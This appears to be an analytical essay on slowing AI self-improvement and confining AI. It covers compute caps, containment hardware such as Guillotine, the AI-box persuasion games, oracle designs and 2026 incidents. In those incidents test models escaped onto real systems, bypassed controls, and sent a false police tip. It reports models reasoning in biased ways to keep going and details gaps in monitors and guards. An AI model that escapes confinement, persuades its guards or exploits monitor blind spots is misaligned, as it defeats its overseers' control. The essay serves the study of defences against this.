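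Critics of the explosion argument expect a shortage of computing power to limit self-improvement even without a rule. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that faster engineers can write and debug experiments in hours instead of days, but still need computer time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works, so experiments pile up as the engineers speed up.

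*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour produces only about 3.5 times as much progress. In the simple model above, doubling AI labour would then raise the research input by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Even with r at 2, each doubling would take about 0.97 times as long as the one before, which is close to steady growth. The true figure may be between 0.7 and 0.97, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need.

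Davidson considers another reason estimates of r may be too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one of his invented examples, a design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at a small scale and fourfold at a large one. Companies have been enlarging their training runs every year, so some of the progress they measure comes from the increase in scale, which would mostly stop during a software-only explosion. Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before the scale has changed much. In another invented example, a measured gain of about threefold falls to 2.5-fold when training compute stays the same. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

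### How much of AI research AIs already do

The best evidence on whether the self-improvement loop has begun comes from inside the AI companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26 percent of that work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

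Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation, so the company relied on its own AI to judge how much work its AI does. If the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is still hard to explain as a rating error. The figure doesn't weight tasks by importance, so it doesn't mean research has become 26 percent faster.

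Other tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately selected moments when that choice was poor.

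*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

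Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis is the part of the assessment most relevant to the dispute about compute.

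Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers for experiments, and those computers also speed up progress. Allowing for them reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR found that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli counts all the compute that goes into research, so the two claims are compatible. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute could slow a takeoff considerably.

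OpenAI's figures also show faster progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, using part of its own code as the test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures don't show how much of the speedup came from AI researchers, because larger training runs also reduce loss.

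The evidence suggests a real acceleration at Anthropic of between 1.4 and 2 times, with AI responsible for a large part of it. That doesn't show that r is above 1, because any good new tool would be expected to speed a company up once. Only a series of ever shorter doublings would show that each improvement was speeding up the next.

### Thresholds for research ability

Several developers have safety frameworks with thresholds for AI research ability that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards or a closer look at the risks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, sets its highest threshold at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer can confirm the second only after months of fast progress. In the invented example above, several months would be enough for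 more than one doubling.

Anthropic's threshold concerns whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research, and in practice the argument has been about whether it has doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly stated in August that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. In a confidential version of the statement, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that progress had become 1.97 times as fast.

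METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". If a company may have passed a threshold months earlier and still isn't sure, that threshold gives poor warning of a process that might be speeding up.

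Estimates differ on how much a company's overall progress speeds up when its individual staff become more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic judged that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that progress would double if researchers' work became about five times as fast. Depending on which estimate is used, the same survey result could place a company far below the threshold or almost at it.

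METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report on similar grounds in a May review. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's staff survey too small and too crude to establish this. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Any threshold that waits for full automation has this serious gap, since a hard takeoff could begin while people were still doing a small part of the research.

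Even if a threshold is accurate, whether it limits self-improvement depends on what the company must do after reaching it. The company that would have to slow down usually also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

### Caps on compute

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. Its main attraction is that large training runs need many chips in one or a few places, where the chips are fairly easy to count. But the cap limits only the compute that goes into a model, and software progress lets developers get more capability from the same compute.

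*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a reason to think this gap is large. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

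In a hypothetical example, a government caps training at 10^26 operations and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two years, a developer who obeys the cap can train a model as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^26 operations at the start. If Davidson is right that some algorithms help only at larger scales, the cap also slows algorithmic progress a little. But even if efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of 3, the two-year figure is still about six times the cap. To keep capability constant, the government would have to cut the permitted compute by more than half every year, and it would need to know the companies' algorithmic secrets to set the right rate.

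Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so a cap on *research* compute would limit the source of the algorithmic progress that a cap on training compute misses.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing self-improvement by shifting compute away from capabilities research. Each company would log everything its chips do and sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, such as serving customers or pure safety research. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent.

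On the formula that Tadepalli uses, cutting the compute for experiments by that much would reduce the pace of progress to about 58 percent of what it was, if labour stayed the same. Labour would have to grow about 2.7-fold to cancel the effect, which is a concern as AIs supply more and more of it. But Dean and Larsen also count the compute that runs AI researchers inside the company, so their limit would reduce AI labour too. If AIs did all the research and both inputs fell by the same proportion, the pace would drop to about 30 percent. A limit on compute therefore becomes stronger as AIs replace human researchers, which is unusual among takeoff limits. The limit needs to cap the amount of research compute as well as its share of the company's total, because a company that owned 3.3 times as many chips could spend 20 percent of them on research and have as much research compute as before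 the limit.

The weak point is sorting capabilities research from other work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work than miss real capabilities research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but the limit would then also cover the compute it uses to improve safety and serve customers. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for example by using computers elsewhere or mislabelling its research. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

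Another proposal is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such limits would capture algorithmic progress that a compute cap misses. However, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stop at the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models better researchers. Companies would also have to agree on the test text, since a loss that OpenAI measures on its private code can't be compared with one that Anthropic measures on different text.

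### Human approval and bans on automated research

A rule that a person must approve every change to an AI or its training code would keep people involved while still allowing AI to help. Hardware that stopped a running model from changing its own code would not be a substitute, because current AIs contribute mainly by helping to build their successors. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and a rule meant to limit takeoff would use that bottleneck to slow development down.

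Someone can approve a change under this rule without understanding it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If review time stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Companies can also use AIs as reviewers, and Anthropic has Claude read proposed changes before they are merged. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Those bugs were accidental, and an AI that deliberately inserted one would probably hide it better.

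A ban on automated AI research would go further and remove AI from the design effort. Its effect would depend on where it drew the line. Going by Anthropic's figures for August 2026, a ban on fully autonomous research would have affected none of the work, a ban on AI-led research about a quarter, and a ban on any substantial AI collaboration more than 90 percent. The middle option is easy to evade, since a company could involve a person slightly more in each task and reclassify it. The strictest option is clearer, but it would be costly to the companies, and an inspector would have to find out how they had produced each idea and each piece of code. A secret project would escape any such ban, as Barrett and Baum warn it would escape review boards.

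Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", a standard that would permit a great deal of automation. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person would steer far more work than before. If so, a rule that only kept a person in charge of each project might barely slow the takeoff.

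## Cutting the AI off from the outside world

If takeoff limits fail, developers can still try to keep the AI away from the networks, machines and people it would need in order to take over. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the customer using it.

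### Lampson's problem and two definitions for AI

Suppose a customer gives private financial records to a tax program that a stranger wrote. The program could save the records in a file that the stranger can read, or hide them in something it is supposed to produce, such as the bill. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, which is anything that carries information without being intended to. For example, the program might vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine could observe the changes. Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but thought total isolation impractical.

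Yampolskiy adapted Lampson's confinement problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). By his definition, an AI is confined if it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. Lampson was concerned with information going out, because he wanted to protect the customer's secret. Yampolskiy's definition also covers information coming in, since anything an AI learns about the outside world might help it escape.

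Barrett and Baum instead define confinement as successful if the AI's effect on the world is too small to give it a decisive strategic advantage. Confinement can meet one definition without meeting the other. If a confined AI slips an unauthorised weather forecast into a log file and a technician reads it, confinement has failed by Yampolskiy's definition but succeeded by Barrett and Baum's, because the AI is no closer to taking over the world. If a government authorises an AI to run its banks, power stations and weapons factories, and the AI only ever sends approved messages through approved channels, confinement has succeeded by Yampolskiy's definition, but the AI may already have most of what it needs to take over.

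Barrett and Baum's definition is closer to what people want to prevent, but it is hard to test. An engineer can search for unauthorised messages and sometimes measure how much information a channel carries, whereas nobody knows how large an effect a superintelligence would need. Even a channel that carries little information can be dangerous. The answers to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each can form only about a million different messages, far too few for a persuasive speech. A single wrong answer could still be disastrous if the question was whether to launch a missile. Developers therefore have to limit the channels and judge what each authorised one could be used to do.

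### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) turned these definitions into a list of engineering requirements. Its proposed container is added to the software an AI runs on and lets researchers test the AI safely, even if they don't know its goals or capabilities.

One hypothetical example is an AI whose only goal is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them skip levels or reach otherwise impossible scores. An AI that explored such bugs thoroughly might find more of them in the software that runs the game, and could end up controlling the server that software runs on. It would not have planned an escape, because it would treat the bugs as part of its normal environment. A container therefore has to hold an AI that is only pursuing its task, as well as one that is trying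 to get out.

Some of the requirements keep the AI from tampering with its surroundings. The container has to block every channel the developers didn't intend, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It has to let the developers restore the hardware to its original state after each test, so that nothing the AI leaves behind carries over to the next test. It also has to keep simultaneous tests from communicating with each other.

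The other requirements keep observations of the AI trustworthy. An AI that could edit its own log files could make a failing container look secure. Babcock and colleagues therefore want the logs to be outside its control, and any programmer who pauses the AI to be able to see the computation it really performed. Researchers should be able to repeat a test exactly, with extra instruments, to find out why something happened. The container also needs tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the AI down if it misbehaves. The AI must not be able to remove them or study them in detail.

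Air-gapping, or disconnecting the computer from all networks, meets only part of the first group of requirements. It reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test results or the hardware. It is also harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may connect something to get round a technical problem.

Any single barrier is likely to have flaws. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, checked a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They propose nesting several different kinds of barrier, with alarms between them. If the AI gets through the innermost barrier, the developers can shut it down before it gets through the next. This helps only if the alarm is faster than the AI and the barriers don't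 share a weakness.

These measures take money and time. Babcock and colleagues (2016) call a measure light if it is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the AI or its developers, and heavy if it severely reduces the AI's usefulness. An off switch within easy reach is light, while allowing the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions is heavy. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for AIs that had shown they could improve themselves. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, which suggests that the leading companies are already close to having such AIs.

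A container that is too inconvenient may be worse than a weaker one. The *Guidelines* warn that researchers might put up with a secure system until it got in their way, then break something essential to work around it. The *Guidelines* also accept that containment is not a long-term solution, and present it as a way to test AIs until researchers can build ones that learn human values and let people correct them.

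### A design for a strong container

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) describe what a strong container might look like. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in isolation and controls its access to the machine. Ordinary hypervisors often share a processor with the software they run, which can let that software learn things about the hypervisor. Guillotine puts the hypervisor and the AI model on separate processors with separate memory. The hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, or cut its power, but the model has no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

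In a Guillotine system, the model can reach other devices only by sending a request to the supervisor, which examines it and can log or refuse it. The hardware also keeps the model from adding new executable code while it runs, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself. Each Guillotine system identifies itself to any computer it contacts and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to stop several AIs from improving one another.

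Before anyone loads a model, a control computer checks that the hardware and the supervising software are genuine. Inspectors also visit periodically, partly to check that nobody has added equipment, since a model might persuade a technician to do so. If the system detects misbehaviour, it can move the model to a stricter level of isolation.

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It works normally, through supervised channels |
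| Probation | The supervisor restricts some channels or keeps fuller logs |
| Severed | It loses all its channels but stays switched on so that people can examine it |
| Offline | The machines lose power and the cables disconnect, reversibly |
| Decapitation | The cables are physically damaged, so someone has to replace them by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the machines |

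The last three levels are elaborate versions of Turing's off switch, and they don't depend on the software working. The supervising software can make the isolation stricter by itself but can never relax it. At least five of the seven human administrators must vote to relax the isolation, and at least three to tighten it. If the supervising software and the control computer lose contact, the system goes offline.

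None of this helps if developers run their models elsewhere, so Mickens and colleagues want the law to require Guillotine, or something like it, for any model that poses a risk to society as a whole. They admit that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that comply.

Guillotine is a proposal and reports no working version or test. It would need specially designed processors, and it rests on some large assumptions. The most important is that a detector can recognise when a model is misbehaving. The paper treats this detector as a trusted component and only sketches how it might work. If the detector misses an AI that behaves well while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, the model stays at the standard level and the five stricter levels are never used.

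The ban on new executable code also doesn't cover a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and most of what the model can do depends on them. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the memory that holds the weights. But neither the ban nor this protection would stop a model from helping engineers design its successor on other machines. Their design also assumes a model that is already trained and in use, so developers would need another way to contain models in training.

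### The human guard

A container that withstands every technical attack can still fail if the AI persuades the people in charge of it. Someone has to be able to let the AI out, or at least to act on what it tells them. In Guillotine, the seven administrators have this role.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began testing this in 2002 with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky played a confined AI, and a volunteer who doubted that any AI could persuade them to release it played the guard. They talked by text for at least two hours. The guard had to take part in the conversation but could refuse every request for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer money or other real rewards in exchange for release. Both players agreed to publish the result but not the conversation.

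Yudkowsky won the first two games. In three more, where the guards had much more money at stake, he won one and lost two, then stopped playing. Justin Corwin reported a series of 26 games in 2002 and said he had won nearly all of them. Babcock and colleagues note that other people have also won as the AI. Most of these results, both wins and losses, were reported by the players themselves.

These games show that a person can sometimes talk a guard into releasing them through text alone, even when the guard was confident of resisting and stood to lose money, but they don't show how often this would happen. With three wins in five games, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the guards had been a random sample of the population. They were instead volunteers with an interest in the subject. Corwin's larger number of games narrows the statistical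 range but doesn't correct for this self-selection.

The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Without transcripts, nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard or only on someone playing a game. A player might release a pretend AI because the argument was clever, or to draw attention to a danger they believe in, but neither reason would matter much to someone guarding a real one. But a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky or Corwin.

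Researchers now have much better evidence on how persuasive AIs are in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, and measured their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. A model optimised for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. Training a model to persuade could increase its effect by about half, while tailoring arguments to the individual helped very little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

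In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues gave participants a reason to resist persuasion by paying them a bonus for correct quiz answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who was paid a bonus for success, argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants chose that answer about 68 percent of the time when the AI argued for it and about 60 percent when a person did. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best.

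But changing someone's opinion or quiz answer is much easier than persuading a guard to release an AI. The participants had no duty to refuse, no training and no colleagues to consult, and they often had little reason to distrust what they were told. A guard can decide in advance to refuse, whatever the argument. However, the experiments measured average effects, and an AI needs to persuade only one guard once, perhaps the most tired or sympathetic one.

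A guard also has to resist persuasion every day. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance each day of persuading a single guard. Over a year, it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it has to persuade five of seven administrators on the same day, with the same 1 percent chance for each, and each decides independently, its chance over the year is less than one in a million.

Guillotine's voting rule would therefore be excellent protection against a moderately persuasive AI but useless against an extremely persuasive one. If each administrator has a 90 percent chance of giving in, there is a 97 percent chance that at least five will, which is worse than relying on one guard. The administrators also may not decide independently, since an argument that convinces one could well convince the rest. Keeping most of them from talking to the AI would help more than adding votes.

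### The failures of 2026

In 2026 AI companies reported several containment failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, models being tested for cybersecurity skills left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In October Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions, which the company considered less severe, on real websites, including some run by government agencies (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

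Whether confinement failed in one of the October cases depends on how confinement is defined. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This was a failure under Yampolskiy's definition, because nobody had authorised the message. Under Barrett and Baum's definition, confinement held in all of the 2026 incidents, because no model came close to having the power to take over the world. The barriers had little to do with that, however, because the models weren't capable of taking over and, as far as anyone can tell, weren't trying to.

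The developers at first largely blamed their test set-ups. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was offline and in a simulation, so when the model found real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test).

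OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the test, but more to how the models behaved. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these may have had no known solution. The models rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier ways to get an answer. OpenAI also admits it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It described the incident as a "warning shot" and announced more isolated test environments, stricter control of internet access and much more monitoring.

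Critics think that repairing the test environments is not enough. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus argues that nothing guarantees future models won't do similar things, and that people should expect more such incidents. He objects that developers deal with these problems only after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic moved some way towards its critics in September, when it published a longer investigation and withdrew much of its July explanation. The July explanation had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The models had seen considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and had tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and considers both to be faults in the model. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments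 had been offline as intended.

Both explanations can be true, because these failures required both an opening and a model that would use it. But the set-up explains less in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open by mistake, which a more careful configuration might have prevented. OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to stop them, and preventing that requires barriers that can withstand persistent, skilful attempts to get past them.

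Chalmers's proposal to study an AI in a simulated world also looks riskier after these incidents. An AI that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to hold back, and if the simulation leaks, it may do real harm while believing it is in a test. Anthropic found that giving its most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

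### How long the failures went unnoticed

A container is supposed to raise an alarm as well as hold the AI in. In OpenAI's case, the first unintended internet access was on 26 May, and the alert that led to the discovery of the breach came 54 days later, on 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

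Anthropic took even longer to find one of its cases. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents, but missed a fourth from January that was discovered only in August. At least two of the affected organisations did not notice anything until Anthropic told them. These delays would matter far more with a seed AI, which could use two months of unnoticed access to copy or improve itself.

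The three incidents in the first search involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. That failure rate is far too high for a company that runs so many tests. To have less than a 1 percent chance of any failure in 141,006 independent runs, a developer would have to reduce the rate to about one in 14 million. Real runs aren't independent, since a single mistake in the set-up can affect thousands of them. This makes the total number of failures harder to predict, but it also means that fixing one mistake can prevent many failures.

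Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. Guillotine depends on a detector that everyone can trust, but the evidence for such detectors is so far mixed, even in incidents where Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal what it did.

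People are also too slow to act as the main alarm. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" during the breach, according to Fortune (2026). A guard who spent one minute checking each action would have to work for about two weeks without a break to check 20,000 of them.

### From present systems to a seed AI

The 2026 incidents are good evidence against relying on ordinary test environments to hold a seed AI. If current models can get out of them, a more capable AI that wanted to get out almost certainly could. The incidents also confirm what the Super Mario example showed, that an AI can break its confinement without wanting freedom or power. Both companies' models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and a seed AI told to improve itself might similarly treat its confinement as one more obstacle.

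They are much weaker evidence against confinement in general, because the companies had built these environments to run many tests conveniently, and nobody has yet tried to hold a frontier model in anything like Guillotine. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests that it had run inside its own isolation software, and found no case in which a model had broken out to reach systems it wasn't supposed to. That is mildly encouraging, but it concerns only current models and depends on searches that have missed an incident before.

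The barriers would have less to stop if models behaved better. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A seed AI might also behave well in such tests only because it recognised them as tests.

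Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has now cut live web access for internal evaluations. This is a medium or heavy measure in Babcock's terms, because tests without the internet are less realistic and may reveal less about how a model will behave in use. The company accepted this drawback only after a series of real failures. The developers could learn from those failures because the models did limited damage and people could still shut them down. The *Guidelines* warn that many predicted scenarios for a dangerous AI allow no second chance, so a container for a seed AI would have to work the first time anyone needed it.

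## Confining what the AI does and how much it changes

Physical isolation makes an AI safer mainly by making it less useful. Some researchers have looked for designs that let an AI communicate with people but limit what it can say, or that remove its reasons for influencing anything else. Most of these designs combine confinement with goal safety, so they work fully only if the AI pursues the goal or reward its designers gave it.

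### Oracles and safe questions

An oracle keeps much of the benefit of a superintelligence. People could ask it how to make a vaccine, then make the vaccine themselves. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, these include physical barriers, rules about which questions to ask, and "utility indifference", which means adjusting an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle that wanted more power could give answers that led the people acting on them to give it that power.

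Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on confinement proposes asking the AI only "safe questions", which people could answer without it, given enough time. For example, a laboratory that can afford to develop only one of two known treatments might ask which is more promising. The laboratory could have chosen either treatment anyway, so the answer saves time without giving it a plan or invention it doesn't already understand.

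People save little time by using the AI if they check every answer, but if they don't check, the AI can choose whichever answer suits it. Ten questions with two possible answers each lead to 1,024 possible outcomes. If one of those would be a disaster, people who chose at random would reach it about 0.1 percent of the time, but an AI that could foresee it could steer them there every time. Many questions that matter in self-improvement are also safe by Yampolskiy's definition. For example, researchers already decide without help which of two designs to train next, yet an AI that repeatedly answered that question would be directing the development of its successors.

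### An oracle with a short list of answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. The only favorable assumption is that the physical confinement is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

Their low-bandwidth oracle picks from a fixed list of answers that people believe to be safe. For example, it might name the company whose shares will do best next week. It earns 1 if the company comes first and 0 if it comes last, with evenly spaced rewards in between, so naming the second best of five earns 0.75. The oracle might prefer to send a message that would get it released, but the list contains no such message.

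This design can still handle hard questions, including some whose answers people can judge only afterwards. For example, people could ask the oracle which research project to fund, fund both its choice and another picked at random, and then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

The reward for each question has to be final before the next question begins. Otherwise the oracle might spread a harmful plan over several answers that are harmless on their own. Using several oracles doesn't avoid this problem. If people consider any five-bit message safe, each oracle has 32 possible answers. But two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer can produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody has shown that those are safe.

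An oracle can also make its own answer come true. If it predicts that a company's shares will rise and investors rush to buy them, the prediction has partly caused the rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't change when the oracle's answer is announced.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. Each time people ask a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

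reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 0.7 times what it would have been otherwise, plus 0.6 times the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6.

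An oracle aiming to predict what its readers would see could do better by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because the oracle had pushed the profit up. The table compares this oracle with a counterfactual one. For illustration, it assumes that the score is 100 minus the square of the error, that an erasure happens once in 100 questions, and that the automatic judge gives 0 to anything that isn't a forecast.

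| Answer | Reward if the score counts when people read it | Expected reward of a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 − 1.8² = 96.76 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| 10.5 | 100 | 0.01 × (100 − 4.5²) = 0.80 |
| A message that persuades readers to release it | The maximum, by assumption | 0.01 × 0 = 0 |

The counterfactual oracle does best by answering 6. It can be rewarded only in the 1 case out of 100 when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot increase its reward by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram in which the state of the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

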